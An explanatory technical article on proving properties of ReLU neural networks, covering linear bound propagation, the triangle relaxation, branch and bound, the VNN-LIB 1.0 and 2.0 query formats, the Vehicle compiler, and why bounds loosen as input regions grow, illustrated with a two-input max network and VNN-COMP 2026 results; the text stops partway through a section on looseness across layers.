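# Properties that neural network verifiers can state but rarely prove

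## How does a bound-propagation verifier prove a property?

Neural network verification is the task of proving mathematically that a trained network meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. Unlike testing, which checks inputs one at a time, a proof covers the whole set, even when it is infinite. Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the strongest tools in the 2026 round rely on linear bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the values of the network's neurons, layer by layer, until it reaches the output.

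Two things can prevent a verifier from determining whether a property holds. The format in which users write properties may be unable to express it, or the format can express it but the bounds the verifier computes are too loose to settle it in the time available. In the second case, the property is unprovable only in practice. The time limit is often short. VNN-COMP 2026, for example, allowed 116 seconds for each query about its aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Telling the two problems apart requires some knowledge of how verifiers work.

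### Networks, properties and queries

A feed-forward ReLU network alternates two operations. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative entry with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Writing z for the values before a ReLU and y for the values after it, layer i computes

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ y⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ and y⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ⁱ⁾),

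starting from the input, y⁽⁰⁾ = x. The output f(x) is the last z, with no ReLU after it. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron.

A property is a claim of the form "for all x in X, f(x) is in Y", where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. X is usually a box, meaning one interval for each input coordinate.

A local property covers a small box around one known input. For example, a network might correctly classify an image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixel values each, as a 3. The local property is that the network still classifies the image as a 3 when every pixel shifts by up to some small amount ε. A global property covers a box that contains all or much of the input domain. The benchmark cersyve, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, consists of global properties. Its networks are safety certificates for control systems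 with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show, for every state in a bounded state space, that the certificate satisfies the safety constraint and that the system stays in the certified region once it is inside.

Verifiers take the claim in negated form. A query lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and the problem is to decide whether any input satisfies all of them. To check a property, the query combines the box X with the opposite of the desired output condition. For the handwritten 3, the query describes an image inside the box on which some other digit scores at least as high as the 3. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal semantics to the standard text format for queries. It calls a query satisfiable if such an input exists and unsatisfiable if none does. If the query is unsatisfiable, there is no counterexample and the property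 holds.

The possible verdicts are proved, violated (with a counterexample as evidence) and unknown, which includes running out of time. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for an unknown, and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right.

### One bounding pass

Several tools first search for a counterexample, for instance with projected gradient descent, which follows the slope of the network's output towards a violation while staying inside the box. Finding one disproves the property and ends the query. If the search fails, a counterexample may still exist, so the tool then uses bounds to try to prove the property.

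The verifier first turns the property into a statement about a single number. For the handwritten 3, that number is the score for 3 minus the score for a rival digit, and the verifier repeats the calculation for each rival. Because the difference is a linear function of the outputs, the verifier can fold it into the last affine layer and bound it directly. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that this gives a better bound than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting.

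The property holds if the minimum of the difference over the box is positive. Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) notes, so the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound instead. A positive bound proves the property because the true minimum must then be positive too, but if the bound is negative, the true minimum could have either sign.

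A network small enough to follow by hand shows where such numbers come from. It has inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes the larger of the two:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

To fit the definition above, x₂ can pass through its own ReLU, which leaves it unchanged because x₂ is never negative on the unit square. The network then has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂), and its output is their sum. The verifier needs an upper bound on this output, whose true maximum is 1.

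**Interval bounds.** The simplest method tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If the inputs of an affine layer lie in intervals with midpoints m and half-widths r, its outputs lie within Wm + b ± |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU sends the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so its ReLU lies in [0, 1]. The other neuron also lies in [0, 1], so the method bounds the sum by [0, 2]. But an output of 2 would need x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = 1, hence x₁ = 2, which is outside the square. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on x₂.

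**The triangle.** Keeping that dependence means describing each neuron's output as a function of its input, and for many neurons this is easy. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing. If u ≤ 0, it always returns zero. Both cases are linear and cost no precision. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, those whose input can be negative or positive within the box, so that l < 0 < u. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, encloses the bent graph of such a neuron in a triangle with three linear inequalities:

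y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle's corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Every pair (z, y) that the neuron can produce lies on the two lower edges. The triangle is a relaxation because the rest of it consists of pairs the neuron cannot produce. At z = 0, for example, the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to −lu/(u − l). This upper limit is one half when z ranges over [−1, 1].

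Ehlers combines the triangles with the exact equations of the affine layers into a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Interval arithmetic supplies the first l and u for every neuron. Solving the program for each neuron's smallest and largest values then gives narrower ranges, and therefore smaller triangles. The procedure can be repeated with these new ranges. However, *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that linear programming solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors.

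CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't use a solver. It gives each neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, which comes from program analysis. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the two methods as mathematically identical. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is y ≥ αz, where any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. Zhang and colleagues pick α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. Later versions, called α-CROWN, tune the slopes by gradient ascent.

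Limiting each neuron to one upper and one lower line makes verification faster but loses some precision. Baader and colleagues note that carrying all the triangle's edges through the network can make the number of inequalities grow exponentially with depth.

The calculation itself runs backwards. To bound the output from above, the verifier writes it as a linear expression in the neurons of the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The new expression is nowhere smaller than the old one. It now contains the values before the ReLU, which are exact affine functions of the previous layer, so the verifier substitutes those and repeats the step one layer down. At the end only the inputs remain, in an expression of the form Ax + c. Over a box with midpoint x̂ and half-widths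 ε, the largest value of this expression is

Ax̂ + |A|ε + c.

A lower bound works the same way, with the roles of the two lines exchanged and |A|ε subtracted.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must bound every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. It does this by running the same substitution from each neuron back to the input, starting with the earliest layer. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the total as order m²n³ operations. In 2018, they could handle a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take several hours to find the smallest change to one input that would make a 300-neuron network misclassify it.

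### A true claim that one pass does not prove

On the unit square the neuron ReLU(x₂) is stable and equals x₂. The neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, and it enters the output with coefficient +1, so the verifier replaces it with its upper line, (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. This gives

f(x) ≤ x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2.

The result improves on interval arithmetic because half of x₂ has cancelled. The right-hand side is largest at the corner (1, 1), where it equals 1.5. Solving the linear program with the full triangle also gives 1.5, because the upper line is the triangle's top edge. Tuning α does not help either, because the upper bound does not use the lower line. The lower bound is exact. For every α, the substitution leaves αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, whose minimum on the square is 0, the true minimum. Baader and colleagues use this calculation as a step in a proof that no finite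 ReLU network can compute the maximum in a form that the triangle analyses exactly.

The property "the output is at most 1.1" is true. Its query describes a point of the square with an output above 1.1, and no search will find one because none exists. But the bounding pass returns an upper bound of 1.5, which is too high to prove the property, so the verdict is unknown.

Looseness is the distance between the computed bound and the true extreme value, here 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Slack is the distance between the true extreme value and the property's threshold, here 1.1 − 1 = 0.1. A pass proves a true property exactly when the looseness is no greater than the slack, so this pass fails. If the threshold had been 1.6, the slack would have been 0.6 and the same pass would have proved the property.

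In a real network the true maximum is unknown, so the user can't see either distance, only that the bound exceeds the threshold by 0.4. A different network whose output actually reaches 1.5 could give the same figure, and the property would be false for that network.

### Soundness, completeness and splitting

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. The bounding pass is sound because each replacement can only push an upper bound up or a lower bound down. In the example, the computed bound is 0.5 looser than the true bound.

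Sampling does not have this protection. SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, evaluates the network at many points, improves the most extreme ones by optimisation, and reports "unsatisfiable" when the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. That range lies inside the true range, so there can be a violation outside it. The tool's description in the competition report calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound. Such a tool would very likely give the right answer on the claim "at most 1.1", but it would not have proved the claim.

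Soundness has two further limits in practice. Many solvers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Roy and colleagues warn that a proof over the reals may not cover the program that actually runs, so version 2.0 of the format includes a numeric type that query writers can use to explicitly accept that risk. A sound method can also have a faulty implementation. The 2026 organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, and 955 for Agate, an early prototype with a bug in its counterexample output.

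A verifier is complete if it can decide every query in its class, given enough time. A single pass is incomplete. For example, the claim "at most 1.1" is true, but the pass returns unknown, and running it again gives the same result.

Branch and bound overcomes this by splitting the problem into subproblems and bounding each one separately. Input splitting divides the input box into smaller boxes, and activation splitting fixes an unstable neuron as inactive in one subproblem and active in the other. If a subproblem's bound still doesn't prove the property, the verifier splits that subproblem again. In the example, one activation split is enough, because the network computes x₁ when x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ otherwise, and neither exceeds 1.

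For a ReLU network, splitting must eventually end, because a subproblem in which every unstable neuron has a fixed state is linear. Wang and colleagues note that some combinations of fixed states correspond to no input, and that a bounding method that ignores the constraints from earlier splits can fail to detect this. Such a method is incomplete unless the tool also runs a slower check. Even a complete method isn't guaranteed to finish in a practical amount of time.

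The 2026 competition gives an idea of how much one pass can prove without any splitting. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN, tries α-CROWN and then stops. In the competition's regular track, it proved 544 properties and found 1,007 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 and found 1,182. The two tools therefore differ mainly in how many properties they prove.

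Splitting does not account for the whole gap. SuperSimple ran on ordinary processors and took part in 17 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN had a graphics processor, took part in 24, and also uses cutting planes and integer programming. Some of the benchmarks also put a single pass at a disadvantage. For the CIFAR-100 image networks, for example, the proposers had removed the cases that plain CROWN could verify.

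## What can the specification formats state?

A verifier receives its query as two files. One holds the trained network in ONNX, a common format for moving models between machine-learning frameworks. The other holds the constraints in VNN-LIB, which refers to the network's inputs and outputs but doesn't describe the network itself. Roy and colleagues explain that the two are kept separate so that the verifier can work on the same model file that will later run in deployment. The separation also means that when users can't write a condition as a constraint, they can sometimes build it into the network.

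### One network, one run

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which takes its syntax from SMT-LIB, the standard language for general-purpose logic solvers. Each input and output value has a variable, such as X_0 or Y_0, and the user constrains these variables with comparisons joined by "and" and "or". Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input array and one output array. The input region can be a union of several boxes, and the output condition can combine many comparisons.

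The format sets no limit on the size of the region. Take the two-input network from the previous section, which computes max(x₁, x₂). VNN-LIB counts from zero, so x₁ becomes X_0. A query about inputs within 0.05 of the point (0.5, 0.5) looks like this:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.45 X_0) (<= X_0 0.55)))
(assert (and (<= 0.45 X_1) (<= X_1 0.55)))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.1))
```

It asks whether the output can reach 1.1 anywhere in the small box. The same question about the whole unit square is:

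```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X_0) (<= X_0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X_1) (<= X_1 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.1))
```

Only the limits on the inputs have changed. For an MNIST image, a query needs 1,568 comparisons to bound the 784 pixels, whether each pixel may shift slightly or take any value. The verifier's task changes much more than the query's text does. A single bounding pass gives an upper bound of 0.6 on the small box, which proves the property, but it gave 1.5 on the whole square.

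Demarchi and colleagues use a property over a large region as their worked example. The network is for adaptive cruise control and has hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. The property, written as eight inequalities, requires the suggested acceleration to lie between −3 and 1 for every speed from 0 to 50, every relative speed of the car ahead from −50 to 50 and every distance from 0 to 150.

The example also shows a weakness of version 1.0. Demarchi and colleagues write the output constraint as the condition the network should meet, but in VNN-COMP a specification describes a counterexample, so every acceptable acceleration would count as a violation. Version 1.0 had no formal semantics to settle which reading was correct. It also had no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers had implemented incompatible variants of it.

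### Turning several runs into one

A more serious restriction is that a version 1.0 query describes only one run of one network. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains why many global properties need more than one run. Local robustness is defined around a fixed image whose correct label is known, so one run is enough to recognise a violation. Global robustness covers the whole input domain, where there is no such label. A violation is a pair of nearby inputs that the network assigns to different classes, and neither input is a counterexample alone.

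Boetius and Leue reduce such relational properties to ordinary ones by adding two auxiliary networks. The first, which they call net_In, takes a point w from a box W and generates the v inputs to compare. Copies of the tested network f then run on these inputs. The second auxiliary network, net_Sat, receives all the inputs and outputs and returns a single score, which is non-negative exactly when they satisfy the required relation. The combined network is

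f′(w) = net_Sat(x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾, f(x⁽¹⁾), …, f(x⁽ᵛ⁾)), where (x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾) = net_In(w).

The theorem states that f has the relational property if and only if f′(w) ≥ 0 for every w in W. This follows directly from the definitions, because net_In generates exactly the tuples that the property covers, and net_Sat is non-negative on exactly the acceptable ones. The user builds these auxiliary networks by hand from standard layers instead of training them, so they introduce no approximation.

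Monotonicity shows how this works. Suppose the claim is that max(x₁, x₂) never decreases when x₁ increases and x₂ stays the same. The comparison needs two values for x₁, the smaller one first, and one shared value for x₂. The pairs with a ≤ b form a triangle, but W has to be a box. The generating network therefore accepts a and b in any order and sorts them:

net_In(a, b, c) = ((min(a, b), c), (max(a, b), c)), with a, b and c each in [0, 1].

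Sorting needs only ReLUs, because the maximum has the form already shown and min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a). The scoring network subtracts the first output from the second, which gives

f′(a, b, c) = f(max(a, b), c) − f(min(a, b), c).

For a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the two runs receive (0.3, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5). Their outputs are 0.5 and 0.8, so the score is 0.3. Monotonicity in x₁ now means f′ is non-negative on a three-dimensional box, which is a property of one run of one network.

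The definition that Boetius and Leue print differs from this one in two ways. It covers the decreasing case, which only changes a sign, and it lets the inputs other than the chosen one differ between the two runs. The second difference makes the condition much stricter than ordinary monotonicity, because a network can meet it only if the output in question ignores every input except the chosen one. For example, the increasing version would reject max(x₁, x₂), because moving from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.1) raises x₁ while the output falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Requiring the two runs to share the other inputs, as above, fixes the definition without affecting the theorem.

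The table defines the four global properties that Boetius and Leue formalise, with monotonicity in its repaired form. Here ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of v.

| Property | Inputs compared | Condition on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity of output j in input i | x and x′, equal except that x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ | fⱼ(x′) ≥ fⱼ(x) |
| Global robustness | x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ ε |
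| Lipschitz continuity with constant K | any x and x′ | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ K‖x − x′‖∞ |
| Dependency fairness | one input for each value of a sensitive attribute, otherwise equal | some class has the highest score, or ties for it, in every run |

Global robustness limits how far the scores may move, instead of requiring every two inputs within δ of each other to receive the same class. A chain of short steps connects any two points of the domain, so that requirement would force the network to give every input the same class. Boetius and Leue also formalise an alternative in which the classifier has an extra output class that means "not robust here". A pair of inputs then passes if both receive the same class or if at least one receives the extra class. This allows for decision boundaries and for meaningless inputs such as pure noise.

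For Lipschitz continuity, the permitted change in the output depends on the distance between the inputs, so the scoring network has to receive the inputs as well as the outputs. Dependency fairness uses one copy of the network for each value of the sensitive attribute. Boetius and Leue consider it too simple a measure of fairness, since a developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network, but they find it useful as a test case for verification.

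The scoring network can reduce any combination of comparisons joined by "and" and "or" to a single number to check against zero. It encodes "u is at least v" as u − v, then takes the minimum of the scores for "and" and the maximum for "or". The verifier only needs to accept a box of inputs and a lower limit on one output, and to handle networks whose computation branches and rejoins. Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN as a tool that could already do this in 2023.

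Even the one-run format could express relational properties if users built the combined network. Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work, so their theorem shows that these properties can be stated in a form a verifier accepts, but not how often a verifier could prove or disprove them. Copying the network also makes the bounds less precise.

### Several networks in one query

Verification researchers merged networks by hand before version 2.0 of VNN-LIB made this unnecessary. Roy and colleagues object to merging because the solver can no longer share bounds between copies of the same network, and because the merged file is not the one that will run in deployment. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026.

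A version 2.0 query consists of a version number, one or more network declarations and a list of assertions. Without the version line, the monotonicity query for max(x₁, x₂) is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
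(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 U[0]) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (< V[0] Y[0]))
```

The query describes two runs of the network. In the second run, the first input, x₁, is at least as large, the other input is the same, and the output is lower. If the query is unsatisfiable, the network is monotone in x₁. The line "equal-to f" requires g to be the same model file as f, so the solver can reuse results about one copy for the other.

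A related declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights. It lets a user compare a network before and after retraining or quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. A network may also have several inputs, such as an image and its metadata, and several outputs. A "declare-hidden" line names a value computed inside the network so that assertions can constrain it. For example, an assertion can restrict the encoding that an encoder passes to a decoder.

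Every variable has a numeric type, and an assertion cannot compare values of different types. It can add, subtract and multiply variables and constants, compare the results, and join the comparisons with "and" and "or". There is no "not", but users can still express any negation because the opposite of each comparison is another comparison. Multiplying variables together also lets users describe some curved regions, such as the disc X[0]² + X[1]² ≤ 1.

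Formally, a query is the question of whether some assignment of values to all the declared inputs makes every assertion true. Only the inputs are free, because the model files determine every hidden value and output. So a query's meaning depends on the meaning of its ONNX files, but ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any model format must supply, including its numeric types and the function each model computes, and define VNN-LIB relative to that list. They also formalised the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts are consistent.

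### What the grammar leaves out

Some of the remaining gaps are easy to work around. VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine, for example, but one VNN-COMP benchmark needs both to check whether a network's predictions for a power grid obey the physical equations of alternating current. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's proposers moved the equations into the network, which now outputs the size of each violation, so the property only has to limit those outputs. This works for any function that the model format can express and the solver can bound, although the verifier again analyses a larger file than the one in use.

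Other limits come from the form of the query and are harder to avoid.

**Alternating quantifiers.** A single query can settle a claim about some input or about every input, but VNN-LIB cannot nest the two, as in "for every c there is an x such that …". For example, max(x₁, x₂) can produce every value between 0 and 1. A user can ask whether some input makes Y[0] equal to 0.7, but checking the full claim this way would require a separate query for each of infinitely many values.

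The same problem arises in control. The claim "in every state, some action is safe" alternates quantifiers. The user can avoid this by checking "in every state, the action chosen by this controller is safe", because the controller supplies the action as a function of the state. The query then includes the controller as a network and asks whether any state leads to an unsafe choice. This second claim is stronger, since a safe action might still exist in a state where the controller fails.

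**Unbounded time.** Demarchi and colleagues note that the language has no temporal structure. Each query contains a fixed number of network runs. A query can cover ten steps of a control system by connecting ten copies of the controller with a model of the system being controlled, but it can't be used to state that the system stays safe forever.

An invariant can sometimes close this gap. The user chooses a region of safe states and asks the verifier to prove that one step from any state in the region leads back into it. By induction, a system that starts in the region stays there. The cersyve benchmark from the previous section takes this approach. Each of its network files combines the system dynamics, the safety constraints and the control policy, which reduces a claim about all future time to one about a single step from every state. The induction takes place outside VNN-LIB, and someone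 still has to find a suitable region.

To state that a network recognises every image of a stop sign, a specification must define the set of exactly those images. Nobody knows how to write that set as arithmetic over pixels. A box around one photograph of a stop sign is easy to state, but it covers only small variations of that photograph.

Benchmark proposers use several substitutes. MetaRoom, a benchmark about indoor robots, uses images from a camera that moves very slightly along one axis or turns around another. Its proposers record the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement and use these limits as a box. The movement has one dimension, but the box has 5,376 because it lets every pixel vary independently, so it includes images that no camera position would produce. A proof over the box covers the real movement, but the verifier has to prove more than the user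 needs.

Another substitute is a trained image generator. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator. The generator has the same role as net_In in Boetius and Leue's construction, but its images only approximate the intended set. A proof covers the images the generator produces from the permitted inputs, but it cannot show that these include every relevant image a real camera would take.

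### What does Vehicle add?

Vehicle is a higher-level specification language whose compiler produces VNN-LIB queries. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, by Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, describes how the compiler works. The main difficulty is that users often want to reason about quantities that are not inputs of the network, while VNN-LIB provides variables only for the values in the network.

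Their example asks whether positive numbers a₀ and a₁ exist for which f(a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁) > 0. VNN-LIB has variables for the network's inputs, x₀ and x₁, but none for a₀ and a₁. The compiler therefore solves the equations x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁ to get

a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2.

It can then replace the conditions on a₀ and a₁ with x₀ + x₁ > 0 and x₀ − x₁ > 0, and the query no longer contains the user's variables.

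Many networks expect rescaled inputs. With Vehicle, a user can state a property of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in radians and metres per second and include the rescaling in the specification. Daggitt and colleagues report that the ten standard properties of these networks compile into 42 queries in about half a second.

Vehicle also lets users write "for all" and "exists" directly. To compile "for all x, P(x)", it creates a query for an x that violates P and negates the answer. A specification with several such claims becomes a tree of queries joined by "and" and "or". Users can apply several networks, or feed the output of one network into another, and the compiler adds the necessary variables and equations. If a specification mentions f(a) twice, or mentions f(u) and f(v) with u equal to v, only one copy of the network is needed. The compiler looks for such duplicates because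 removing them can greatly reduce the solver's work.

The algebra would be slow if the compiler handled every pixel separately, because general elimination methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. Vehicle first tries to solve for whole arrays and solves for individual entries only if that fails. In tests with robustness and monotonicity specifications of 100 to 6,000 inputs, compilation time grew linearly. When Daggitt and colleagues forced the compiler to work entry by entry, compilation quickly became impractical for robustness specifications.

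Vehicle still rejects nested alternating quantifiers, because VNN-LIB and the solvers behind it support only existential queries. It must also be able to express the user's variables in terms of the network's inputs, so a compiler that can solve only linear equations accepts only linear transformations between the two. Vehicle removes redundant runs but does not otherwise make the queries easier to prove, since it passes them to the same verifiers.

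### What do individual solvers accept?

A particular tool may not support every valid VNN-LIB query. Version 2.0 of the standard therefore defines named subsets of the language and a command-line interface through which a tool can report which features it supports. Roy and colleagues give the example of a tool that accepts only queries about single networks. Its developers can adopt the new format without first adding support for multiple networks, hidden values or nonlinear arithmetic.

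With version 1.0, it was harder to tell a limit of the language from a limit of the tools. Roy and colleagues write that both versions provide the same arithmetic operations, but Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things version 1.0 could not express. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so what a user could write depended on what each tool's parser accepted, which probably explains the disagreement. The LinearizeNN benchmark, which compares an aircraft taxiing controller with a linear approximation, needed an output limit that depended on the input. Citing a limitation of VNN-LIB, its proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, followed by a linear layer that computes the comparison. In version 2.0, the user can write such a comparison directly as an assertion.

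Support for the new features was uneven in the 2026 competition. Every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions of the format, and tools fell back on version 1.0 when they did not support a construct. Four benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0, and six of the 13 tools entered at least one of them. NeuralSAT and NNV, which finished fourth and fifth overall, entered none. The PyRAT team, which came third, had extended its tool to handle multiple inputs and networks. SobolBox accepts only version 1.0. Agate's parser did not yet support strict inequalities, so it could not have read the last line of the monotonicity query above.

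## Why do the bounds loosen as the input region grows?

For the network that computes max(x₁, x₂), one bounding pass gave an upper bound of 0.6 on the box within 0.05 of (0.5, 0.5) and 1.5 on the whole unit square. On a box with half-width r around that point, x₁ − x₂ lies in [−2r, 2r], and the same substitution gives an upper bound of 0.5 + 2r. The true maximum is 0.5 + r, so the bound is too high by exactly r, and this gap grows in proportion to the width of the box.

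This network has only one unstable neuron. In larger networks, a wider input region also makes more neurons unstable, and loose bounds in one layer widen the ranges over which the verifier must relax the next layer.

### The size of one triangle

An unstable neuron has an input z in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, and the top edge of its triangle is the line u(z − l)/(u − l). The vertical gap between this line and the ReLU is the amount by which the relaxation can overstate the neuron's output. To the left of zero the ReLU returns 0, so the gap is simply the height of the line, which increases with z. To the right the ReLU returns z, and the gap is

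u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l),

which decreases with z. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals

g = −lu/(u − l).

The vertical segment of length g at z = 0 splits the triangle into two smaller triangles that share it as a base. Their widths are |l| and u, which add up to u − l, so the total area is g(u − l)/2 = |l|u/2.

For a symmetric range [−r, r], the gap is r/2 and the area is r²/2. Doubling the range doubles the gap and quadruples the area. Some papers define relaxation error as an area, including *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026). But the gap is more informative about the output bound, because that bound is a height.

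A wide range loosens the bounds only a little if it lies almost entirely on one side of zero. The range [−0.1, 10] is five times as wide as [−1, 1], but its gap is about 0.1 instead of 0.5.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the triangle is already the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so better lines cannot shrink it. CROWN uses a larger shape because it keeps only one lower line, y ≥ αz. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) gives that shape's area as (u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2. For a symmetric range from −r to r, the area is r² for any slope α, which is twice the area of the triangle, and it also quadruples when the range doubles.

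These formulas also lose precision because they treat each neuron separately. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) distinguishes the functional loss, which comes from relaxing the ReLU, from the geometric loss, which comes from replacing the set of values a layer can receive with a box around that set. Take two neurons with inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ lie in [−r, r]. Each input ranges over [−2r, 2r], but they cannot both be close to 2r, because their sum, 2x₁, is at most 2r. The possible pairs form a diamond that fills half the box. The true maximum of ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) is 2r, but the two separate upper lines add up to x₁ + 2r, which can reach 3r. A single plane fitted to the diamond, (z₁ + z₂)/2 + r, gives the true maximum of 2r.

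### More neurons become unstable

Suppose a first-layer neuron with weights w has the input value c at the centre of the box. Over the whole box its input ranges from c − s to c + s, where s = r‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. As long as s is no larger than |c|, the neuron is stable and costs no precision. Beyond that point its gap is

g = (s² − c²)/(2s).

With c = 1, the gap is 0 at s = 1, 0.75 at s = 2 and 1.875 at s = 4, so doubling s from 2 to 4 multiplies the gap by 2.5. For very wide ranges, the gap approaches s/2, the value for a symmetric range.

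How soon this happens depends on the number of inputs. In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) studies a layer without biases, with the centre of the box drawn from a standard normal distribution. The value c then has standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of w, and the probability that a neuron is unstable depends on rκ, where r is the half-width and κ = ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This probability is 8% when rκ = 0.1, 68% when rκ = 1 and 95% when rκ = 2. The ratio κ is 1 for a neuron that uses a single input and √d for one that weights d inputs equally. For a neuron that weights 784 inputs equally, κ is 28, so the probability reaches 68% at a half-width of only 0.036. Tang also proves a minimum for the expected looseness of the lower bound, which rises with the half-width, the size of the weights and κ.

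In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues counted unstable neurons in trained networks. Their method compares two runs of a network, so the total of 2,068 ReLUs covers both copies. For each row of the table, they took 45 random verification problems and perturbed a random selection of the inputs.

| Share of inputs perturbed | Mean unstable ReLUs | Share of all 2,068 |
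|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17.2 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 36.0 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 83.4 | 4.0% |
| 100% | 406.2 | 19.6% |

Here the region grows because more inputs are perturbed, while the interval for each input stays the same. This affects a first-layer neuron much as widening the intervals would, since each additional perturbed input adds its absolute weight to ‖w‖₁. Perturbing eight times as many inputs produced about 24 times as many unstable neurons, and the last doubling of inputs multiplied the count by almost five.

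Tang's random layer would not behave like this, because doubling s there can at most double the expected count. One possible explanation is that training leaves most neurons' inputs well away from zero, so few become unstable until the region is fairly large. Loose bounds in earlier layers may also widen the ranges passed to later ones. The published counts do not distinguish between these explanations. The regions were also small by the standards of a global property. The total of 2,068 matches two copies of the study's 1,034-neuron MNIST network, and in that benchmark no pixel moves more than 12/256 from its original value.

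### How does looseness compound across layers?

The maximum of four numbers takes two rounds of pairwise comparison. Let a = max(x₁, x₂) and b = max(x₃, x₄), each computed as before. The second round then computes

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

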